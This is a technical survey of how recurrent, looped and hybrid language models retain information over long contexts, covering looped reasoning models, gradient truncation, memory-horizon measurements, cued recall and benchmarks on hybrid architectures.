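| Test | If states are unfamiliar | If old content interferes | If the update amplifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all new writes | state does not keep growing | state does not keep growing | state keeps growing |
| Freeze the update and retrain only the readout on long texts | recall returns | recall stays poor | recall fails once one direction dominates |
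| Lengthen the text without changing the range of state values | recall survives | recall declines as distinct content accumulates | no amplification to cause a failure |

Zhang and colleagues ran the first test, so their diagnosis is the most secure. The readout test would be the most useful for Mamba-2 because it would show whether the information is still in the state. This test is difficult in a deep network because one layer's output determines what the next layer writes, so a single layer would be a good place to start.

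Chen and colleagues saw the state of Mamba-2 change sharply beyond the training length on a text made only of line breaks. This counts against the simplest version of the interference account, because such a text contains almost no information and can't fill the state with distinct facts. Repeated writes can still accumulate, however. Too little forgetting may produce the unfamiliar states in Mamba-2, in which case both groups are describing the same failure.

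### Models that loop before answering

A network can also run for more steps than it was trained on without reading a longer text, by repeating some of its layers before each answer. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a language model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Its first layers turn the text into vectors e. A block of four layers then repeatedly updates a hidden state, starting from random noise:

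s_i = R(e, s_{i−1})

After r loops, the last layers turn s_r into next-token probabilities. In training, r varied at random around an average of 32. Backpropagation covered only the last eight loops, so the memory needed for training did not depend on r.

This truncation is less harmful than cutting off error signals over time, because every loop receives e again. Backpropagating through the last eight loops therefore trains both the shared block and the layers that computed e, and the hidden state doesn't have to preserve the input.

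| Loops | ARC Easy (%) | ARC Challenge (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 23.0 | 36.1 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 32.5 | 45.1 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 34.4 | 48.7 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 65.2 |

ARC consists of science questions, and HellaSwag asks for the likely continuation of a passage. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 0% with one loop to 42% with 32. Geiping and colleagues say that easier tasks need fewer loops and that HellaSwag accuracy, for example, is close to its peak after eight, but that doesn't match the scores in the table. Their results on ARC Challenge are more convincing. Accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops without worked examples in the prompt, and after about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples.

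After 180 billion tokens, the looped model scored 10% on the mathematics problems, while a version with the same parameters but only one pass through the block scored 2%. This shows that loops can make better use of a given number of parameters. It doesn't show that they make better use of a given amount of computation, because the looped model did much more computation per token.

Two failed training runs show that a model can have a state without using it. In the first, the hidden states of all tokens became nearly identical. In the second, perplexity was the same with one loop as with 32, because the model had learned to ignore the incoming state. Changes to the normalization and a lower learning rate solved the problem without enlarging the state.

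Experiments with small recursive models in 2025 tested the effect of the backward pass's length more directly. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters, sends the error signal back through only the last update of each of its two states. Its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, sends it through a complete cycle of updates. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, who developed the successor, reported that this change raised accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%. A longer backward pass adds no storage when the model runs, so the gain came from better training.

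*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) tested whether looped models could track a changing state through sequences longer than those in training. A moderate number of extra loops at test time extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but accuracy approached chance on much longer sequences. The best results also depended on giving each operation its own token. Enlarging Transformers of fixed depth brought no comparable gain.

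Looped models can become unstable too. *Parcae* (2026) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose state exploded late in training. The state jumped in the first loop, then stayed fairly steady through 24 loops. Normalizing the vectors that enter the loop kept the state smaller.

Each extra loop also takes time, and a standard key-value cache stores separate entries for every loop, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out. With 32 loops, the looped layers would need 32 times the cache of a single pass. Geiping and colleagues found that their model could overwrite these entries after every four loops without scoring lower on a conversation test, so most of the additional storage was unnecessary, at least on that test.

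### Remembering an input and learning to store it

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, memory can be tested separately from credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action led to a reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) did this with T-shaped mazes. In one version, the program sees at the start which way to turn at the far end and must remember it, but the reward comes right after the turn. In the other, it must first choose to go and look at the sign showing which way to turn, and the reward for doing so comes only at the end. Transformers could use observations from 1,500 steps earlier, but they did not improve long-term credit assignment, since keeping an old observation in the cache doesn't identify which old action to repeat.

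Jiang (2026), in *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models*, makes a similar separation for tasks with known correct answers. Jiang divided 1,024-token sequences into blocks of 128 and split the gradient into two parts:

g = g_local + g_far

The local part keeps every loss but stops error signals at the block boundaries. The far part contains the error signals that cross them. In associative recall, only a later query shows whether the network stored a pair correctly. A Gated DeltaNet trained with both parts reached 96.3% accuracy on this task, compared with 0.6% for the same network trained with only the local part. The state was the same size in both cases and passed through every boundary, so the difference came entirely from training.

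When the network had to follow fixed transition rules and was given the correct answer after every step, distant signals contributed only about 2% of the gradient, measured along its overall direction, compared with 26% for recall. Almost none of the error signal remained after 895 steps on the fixed-rule task, yet the network partly learned the rules from nearby errors. A vanishing gradient is therefore a serious problem only if the network can't learn the same thing from nearby steps.

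This also explains why state passing can work without sending error signals between sequences. The Mamba-2 models had already learned to store and retrieve information within 2,048 tokens, and the extra training only had to make them do so from older states. A network that hasn't yet learned to store a pair needs an error signal from the query that uses that pair.

Jiang's own method strengthens distant error signals. At each block boundary, it multiplies the signal by a positive number chosen to offset shrinkage, which leaves the signal's direction unchanged. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies by 1, and truncated backpropagation by 0. With 128 stored pairs and training on about 1,000 tokens, the method raised recall at 128,000 tokens from 25.6% to 41.7%. Since the number of pairs stayed fixed, the network improved at keeping pairs for longer, not at holding more of them.

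The method is less reliable than these figures suggest. Jiang chose its settings using the same lengths that were used to test it. In one experiment with a larger network, it reduced accuracy by 4 to 9 points on computations longer than those in training. In a language model trained on 4,000-token sequences, it lowered the loss on books of 128,000 tokens by only 0.006 nats.

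## Measurements on language models

Researchers measure the memory horizon of a trained language model by removing or shuffling the distant text and checking how much the predictions worsen, by reading the decay rates of the recurrent layers, or by changing one early token and comparing the outputs. These methods can give very different horizons for the same model.

### Removing text, reading decay rates and changing tokens

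Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, tested LSTM language models by removing and shuffling text. Text more than about 200 tokens back barely affected the average prediction error, and word order stopped mattering beyond about 50 tokens. They concluded that the LSTMs kept only a rough impression of the topic from distant text. However, an average error can hide rare but important uses of that text.

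Decay rates show how long a stored value could last, but not whether the model uses it. In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, the slowest head of the matrix memory has a time constant of 322 tokens. The paper calls this a half-life, but at a constant decay rate a stored value would lose half its strength after about 223 tokens.

The same model's state vector has a much shorter horizon. With the average vector subtracted, the similarity between one state and the next was 0.31, and it fell to about zero by 256 tokens. The average vector corresponds to common words such as "and" and "the". Its length is 107, compared with 132 for a typical state, so two states that share only the average vector would have a raw similarity of (107/132)², or 0.66.

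The paper reports no test of whether the model still works with the slow heads disabled. A similar model trained without any matrix memory had a perplexity of 23.5, compared with 18.1 for the model with it. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 1.5% without the memory and 14.6% with it. The matrix memory is clearly useful, but the benefit could come from heads with a time constant of five tokens as easily as from the slowest head.

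Changing an early token tests the memory of the whole network, including any attention layers. The experimenter runs the model on two texts that differ only in that token and compares the outputs many steps later. Replacing the token works better than slightly changing its vector, because a reliable memory such as the latch barely responds to small changes. The measured horizon also depends on the token, since a model may retain a name for much longer than a comma.

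Researchers can also look for old content directly in the state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, measured how small changes in Mamba's states affect its final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and used the result to translate states into words. In Mamba-2, this revealed unstated intermediate ideas better than the same method applied to the vectors passed between layers, with scores of 0.80 and 0.46 on arithmetic prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words from earlier in a list also stayed readable in the state.

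However, models do not always use a readable concept in the expected way. When Wang and Reid edited the concept in two-step questions, the models often named the new concept instead of answering the question about it.

### Stable prediction without memory

A model can also predict text well for as long as it runs while remembering nothing old. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models*, define three horizons to keep these abilities apart:

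- The stability horizon is how long the model can run before its prediction error rises by more than a chosen amount.
- The access horizon is how far back a token can be and still change the output, which makes it a form of memory horizon.
- The utility horizon is how far back the necessary information can be while the model still reaches a chosen score on a task.

Their proof that the first can be infinite while the others are short has four steps:

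1. Take a source of text in which the next token depends only on the last W tokens, and a model that computes the correct probabilities from those W tokens.
2. The model's predictions are as good as possible at every position, so its error never rises and its stability horizon is infinite.
3. Now show the model a random symbol, follow it with W unrelated tokens, and ask for the symbol.
4. The model's state contains only the last W tokens. Changing the symbol cannot change the answer, so the model can do no better than chance.

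A stream of fair coin flips is the simplest example. A model that always gives heads a probability of one half makes the best possible predictions without remembering any flips.

The proof shows only that such a model can exist. To test real systems, Cao and colleagues gave a pretrained Transformer a window of 2,048 tokens and ran it on a stream of 128,000. They also hid random facts in the stream and later asked the model about them in questions with four possible answers.

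The StreamingLLM system always keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens, because many Transformers put a lot of attention on the first tokens whatever they contain. Softmax attention weights must add up to 1, so dropping those tokens shifts their weight onto all the others and disrupts the model.

| System | Perplexity at 128,000 tokens, relative to 2,000 | Recall from 16,384 tokens back (%) | Relative time per token |
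|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 2,048 tokens | 5.40 | 25 | 1.00 |
| StreamingLLM | 1.04 | 25 | 1.03 |
| Latest 2,048 tokens, recomputed at each step | 1.02 | 25 | 7.80 |
| Window with a recurrent memory | 1.08 | 46 | 1.12 |
| StreamingLLM with retrieval from an external store | 1.05 | 78 | 1.35 |
| Full cache | 1.00 | 96 | 38.0 |

StreamingLLM's perplexity hardly changed over the stream, but its recall was at chance. Keeping eight initial tokens instead of four did not change recall of information from 4,096 tokens back, while doubling the window raised it from 26% to 91%.

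Cao and colleagues state that ordinary tokens cannot affect the output after leaving the window. This is strictly true only if the model recomputes the window at each step. In a Transformer with several layers, the stored keys and values of recent tokens depend on older tokens that may since have left the window. Information from old text could therefore pass from layer to layer and travel much further than 2,048 tokens. The chance-level recall suggests that the model made little use of such information.

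Their summary of the measured horizons gives the recurrent memory an access horizon of 4,096 tokens at a threshold of 75% recall, but the reported recall at that distance was 70%. At 16,384 tokens, recall was still 46%, well above chance. The original definition requires only some effect on the output, so by that definition the access horizon was at least 16,384 tokens.

### Telling a model what it will need

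Cao and colleagues recommend hiding the question until the model has read the text, so that it cannot store only the answer. Park and Yang instead named the person the question would be about before presenting a list of fictional biographies, to test whether recurrent models can store information selectively. They call this task cued recall, and they measure the effect of the cue as recall with it minus recall without it.

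Of the architectures tested, only RWKV-7 responded reliably to the cue. With 16 biographies, the cue's effect on the others was within a few percentage points of zero, even though they recalled just 5–10% without it and so had ample room to improve. In one series of RWKV-7 models, the largest effect grew from 18 percentage points at 2.9 billion parameters to 42 at 7.2 billion and 52 at 13.3 billion.

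RWKV-7 seemed to match the text of the cue without processing much of its meaning. Giving it a full name or an exact detail from the biography raised recall by up to 30 points, but giving the person's initials, the decade of birth or the type of detail in the question did not help. Telling the largest model to remember a person raised recall by 46 points, and telling it to ignore that person still raised recall by 35.

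Park and Yang suggest that language models rarely learn a better strategy from ordinary text than storing whatever matches a name already mentioned, because the text seldom indicates what a later question will be about. The strategy is reasonable because a text that returns to a subject usually repeats the same name.

Fine-tuning on 12,000 examples made the cues much more effective. RWKV-7's recall rose from 8% to 97% with 256 biographies and an exact name as the cue. Gated DeltaNet learned to retain a cued record, but not to retain many records at once. Its recall on lists of up to 256 reached 84–93% with a cue but stayed low without one.

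The fine-tuned models still relied mostly on matching. An instruction to ignore the person in the question raised recall by 58 points in Gated DeltaNet, 42 in DeltaNet and 9 in RWKV-7. RWKV-7 also learned to use initials, which added 20 points in one version and 36 in a larger one. No model learned to use a cue about the type of detail, though a sixth of the training examples contained one.

Models trained from scratch on random keys and values made better use of the cue. A four-layer RWKV-7 with a state of 16,384 numbers recalled 95% of cued records from lists of 1,024, but only 7.5% of uncued ones. Training on longer lists extended cued recall but did not change uncued recall, so cued recall depends on length generalization and uncued recall depends on memory capacity.

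The cue began to help with fewer records in models with smaller states. With 128 records, it raised recall by 77 points in a model with a state of 8,192 numbers, by 28 points with 16,384 and by almost nothing with 65,536. The largest model never learned to use the cue when training lists had at most 512 records. When trained on lists of up to 1,024, it learned to use the cue, which then raised recall by up to 79 points.

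Park and Yang located the cue by copying parts of the state from a run with the cue into a run without it. Copying the first layer's state, taken just after the cue, restored recall, while copying the states of layers 2 to 4 had no effect. The first layer stores the cue and passes it to later layers, which use it to determine what to write.

These models need at least two layers because each layer computes its gates only from its current input. An LSTM could do the same in one layer because its gates also depend on its previous state.

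Architecture still affected how reliably training found this solution. RWKV-7 learned it in every run. Gated DeltaNet, whose state is the same size, needed either three times as much training or training that began with shorter lists.

### When a small state improves learning

Park and Yang also found that a limited memory can help a model learn general patterns. They gave models some of the pixels of a handwritten digit, in random order, and asked for the values of pixels already shown. A model with enough memory can solve this by copying. They then asked the trained models about pixels that had not been shown.

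| Model | Shown pixels | Missing pixels |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Transformer | 1.00 | 0.50 |

These scores average the accuracy on ink and on background, so guessing gives 0.5. The Transformer copied the pixels it had and predicted background everywhere else. RWKV-7 drew most of the missing digit. When the researchers replaced the visible pixels with those of a different but similar digit, its score dropped to 0.64, so it was not simply drawing an average digit. It scored 0.80 on letters, which it had never seen.

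The state had enough bits to store a whole image, since it held 9,216 numbers and an image had only 784 black or white pixels. But Lindqvist and Orvieto measured a capacity of one random pair per 32 state numbers, and at that rate the state would hold only about 288 pixels as separate entries. Learning the shapes of digits was probably easier than storing every pixel.

Limiting a Transformer's memory had a similar effect. In another task, models had to reconstruct letter-shaped patterns from a third of their cells. A Transformer with a full cache had an average error of 1.63 on the missing cells, compared with 0.73 when it could keep only 288 tokens. RWKV-7 had its lowest error, 0.59, with a state of 256 numbers, but only when the cue gave little indication of which cell would be asked about. With a precise cue, the model with this small state could store the few relevant cells and never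 learned the letters.

A memory limit has to apply during training to improve predictions. Transformers trained with a short attention window predicted missing values better than those trained with a full cache in all five pairs of runs. Imposing the same window on a model already trained with a full cache made its predictions worse. Limiting memory also gave no benefit when the values were random, since there was no pattern to learn.

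These experiments used small models and do not show that a smaller state would improve a general language model. Even in digit classification, a network that received the pixels as a two-dimensional image learned from fewer labels than RWKV-7 did.

### Hybrid models in use

Several released models combine recurrent layers with attention, often using three recurrent layers for each attention layer. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that attention recalls precise details while recurrent layers efficiently track a changing state. Hybrids also use much less memory than attention-only models. In Olmo Hybrid, the state of one recurrent layer takes about 1 megabyte, while the cache of a typical attention layer in a model of this size takes 128 megabytes at 32,000 tokens.

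*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a hybrid model with a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. Each had 48 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion were active per token. Three in four of the hybrid's layers used KDA, a form of the delta rule. After training on 1.4 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored 84.3 on the RULER tests at 128,000 tokens, against 81.3 for full attention. A hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers scored 80.5, so the gain depended on the type of recurrent layer. Compared with full attention, the KDA hybrid needed up to 75% less cache and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

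Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also uses KDA (Kimi, 2026). Qwen3.8 uses Gated DeltaNet, as Qwen3.5 does. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has a small component that selects which blocks of the cache its attention layers read.

Some models, such as Gemma 3, alternate full attention with attention over a short window. Hymba runs recurrent and attention heads side by side within a layer. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes DeepSeek-V4.1, which saves memory by compressing its cache and sharing parts of it between layers.

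*Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill, Li and colleagues, gives a further reason for recurrent layers. It proves that attention and Gated DeltaNet together can express some tasks that neither can express alone. The model's recurrent layers allow negative eigenvalues, which help track a changing state. Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear do not use this extension.

Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters and closely resembles an earlier Transformer, Olmo 3. The table gives their RULER scores after training on long texts. To adapt a model to longer texts, YaRN adjusts its position codes and DroPE removes them.

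| Model and method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

Merrill and colleagues report that Olmo Hybrid gains 14.1 points over Olmo 3 at 64,000 tokens. The gain falls to 6 points when both models use YaRN, and they give no result for Olmo 3 with DroPE. Three in four of Olmo 3's layers could attend to only the latest 4,096 tokens, and Olmo Hybrid replaced those layers with recurrent ones. The comparison is therefore evidence that recurrent layers do better than short attention windows, but it provides little evidence about how they compare with full attention.

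The choice of recurrent layer also affects how efficiently a model learns. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* reports that the Gated DeltaNet hybrid did best in smaller training experiments, followed by pure Gated DeltaNet and the standard Transformer. A hybrid with Mamba-2 layers did worse than the Transformer.

### Faster forgetting in reasoning models

Lowering the decay rates of a hybrid after training can shorten its reasoning. Mia and Amini edited Qwen3.5 models, whose recurrent layers compute each decay rate as

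α = e^(−λδ)

Here δ depends on the current token and λ is a fixed number for each head. Doubling λ squares every decay rate. In a head with a constant decay rate of 0.99, the rate would fall to 0.98 and the half-life from 69 to 34 tokens. The edit changes only 288 numbers in the smallest model and 768 in each of the larger ones, with no further training.

Doubling λ, which speeds up forgetting, shortened the models' reasoning by 12–19% on a held-out set of mathematics problems and by 23–39% on visual ones, with no detected loss of accuracy. Slower forgetting lengthened the reasoning by up to 61% and lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 settings. On one set of problems, faster forgetting raised the smallest model's accuracy from 66.5% to 76.0%, mainly because the model finished more answers within the token limit.

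These results are weak evidence about recall because the attention layers could still look up any earlier token, and the reasoning was much shorter than the texts the models could handle. The results do suggest that the decay rates set by training are not always the best for a particular use.

### How much of a full cache a Transformer uses

A Transformer with a full key-value cache keeps all tokens but may not use them well. In the Kimi Linear comparison, full attention scored 81.3 at 128,000 tokens, although every answer was still in its cache. Park and Yang cite earlier studies in which a Transformer's recall depended on a passage's position in the text and dropped sharply when the question shared no words with the passage.

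The length of the training sequences also affects how much a model can recall. Park and Yang fine-tuned Pythia, a Transformer originally trained on 2,048 tokens at a time, on lists of up to 256 biographies. The model recalled nearly everything from lists of 32 biographies, or about 2,500 tokens, but failed on lists of 64 or more.

Measuring a language model's memory requires tests that depend on distant text. Ai2 compared three: RULER; HELMET, which covers a broader set of tasks; and LongPPL, which measures perplexity only on tokens that depend on distant context. The results correlated closely, so perplexity can be a useful measure of memory if researchers select the right tokens.

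Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, tested whether models could work out the current situation from a long log of changes. Each log listed events such as granting or withdrawing a service's permission to use a database, and the model had to decide whether the service could act now. They used pairs of logs that differed only in one detail or in the order of the decisive events and had opposite correct answers.

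Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored 72–86% on logs of 8 or 16 events but only 48–55% on logs of 256, where guessing gives 50%. Longer logs and more events about other permissions both reduced accuracy. Extra changes to the permission being asked about had little effect, so the main difficulty seems to have been the irrelevant material.

The same models did much better when they received a short description of the current permissions instead of the log. Guo and Guo define a model's operational horizon as the shortest log length at which this description beats the full log by a margin fixed in advance. For gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with 120 billion parameters, the horizon was about 1,024 events. At that length it scored 87% with the full log and 99% with the description, which used about a twentieth as many tokens. At 256 events it scored 95% with the log, so this stronger model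 had a longer horizon.

### Keeping an explicit record

Such a description has to be built as events arrive. In Guo and Guo's system, a language model converts one line at a time into a standard form, and ordinary code then applies the rules and updates a table. With 256 events, models answering from this table scored 80–89%.

Language models were much worse at maintaining the record themselves. Qwen2.5-14B converted 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly, but when it had to rewrite its own summary every 16 events, its answers fell to chance after 256 events. The final summaries used an average of 171 of the 256 available tokens, so lack of space did not cause the failure. The model had dropped permissions that seemed inactive, and only 8 of 80 summaries still mentioned the permission in the question.

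Keeping selected lines of the log can also fail, no matter how good the model that reads them is. Suppose the log records m events in which an administrator alternately grants and withdraws one permission, beginning and ending with a grant. A program keeps b lines based on their similarity to the question, ignoring their order in time. Swapping the last two events reverses the correct answer, but the model can detect the swap only if the program kept at least one of those two lines.

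There are (m − 1)/2 withdrawals and one more grant than that. The program cannot tell the last event of either kind from the earlier ones, so the chance that it kept either of the last two is at most 2b/(m − 1). If it kept neither, the reader has to guess. The probability of error is therefore at least

1/2 − b/(m − 1)

With 41 events and four saved lines, this is 40%. Keeping the latest valid event for each item avoids the problem entirely.

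The bound does not apply to a model that reads the full log, because the log contains everything necessary. Guo and Guo also found that a search program could match the table at 256 events if it was told which lines affected the permission in question. The table, by contrast, can be built before the question is known, and its size depends on the number of items rather than the length of the log. But it works only if someone can specify what to track and how each event changes it, which is fairly easy for permissions and much harder for a novel or an open-ended conversation.

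### Data, scale and prompt format

Most comparisons between released models mix differences in memory with differences in training. Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* explains that Olmo Hybrid used a newer data mixture and a different learning-rate schedule from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Either could account for part of its higher scores. The DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet models that ignored Park and Yang's cues were trained on 100 billion tokens, with different data from RWKV-7's. Their results alone don't show whether the architecture or the data was responsible, so the models trained from scratch are more informative.

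An ability can also appear to be missing because the tested model is too small. In one series of RWKV-7 models, the effect of a cue nearly tripled as model size increased, so testing only the smallest model would have suggested a weak response.

Park and Yang found that when they stored Gated DeltaNet's parameters as 16-bit numbers during fine-tuning, most updates rounded to zero and only 3.6% of the parameters could change. Without 32-bit copies of the parameters, they might have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

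The format of the prompt and the answer can change a recall score even when memory stays the same. Park and Yang started each answer for the model, for example with "Milica's date of birth is", so it only had to supply the date. When models had to write the whole answer, recall failed on shorter lists. Lindqvist and Orvieto likewise found that repeating the words before the answer raised recall severalfold.

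Some answers are also easier to guess than the number of options suggests. Park and Yang tested RWKV-7 on picking out a person's email address from 16 options built from the same name. Without the biographies in its input, the model gave the correct address a probability of about 35%, compared with 6% by chance.
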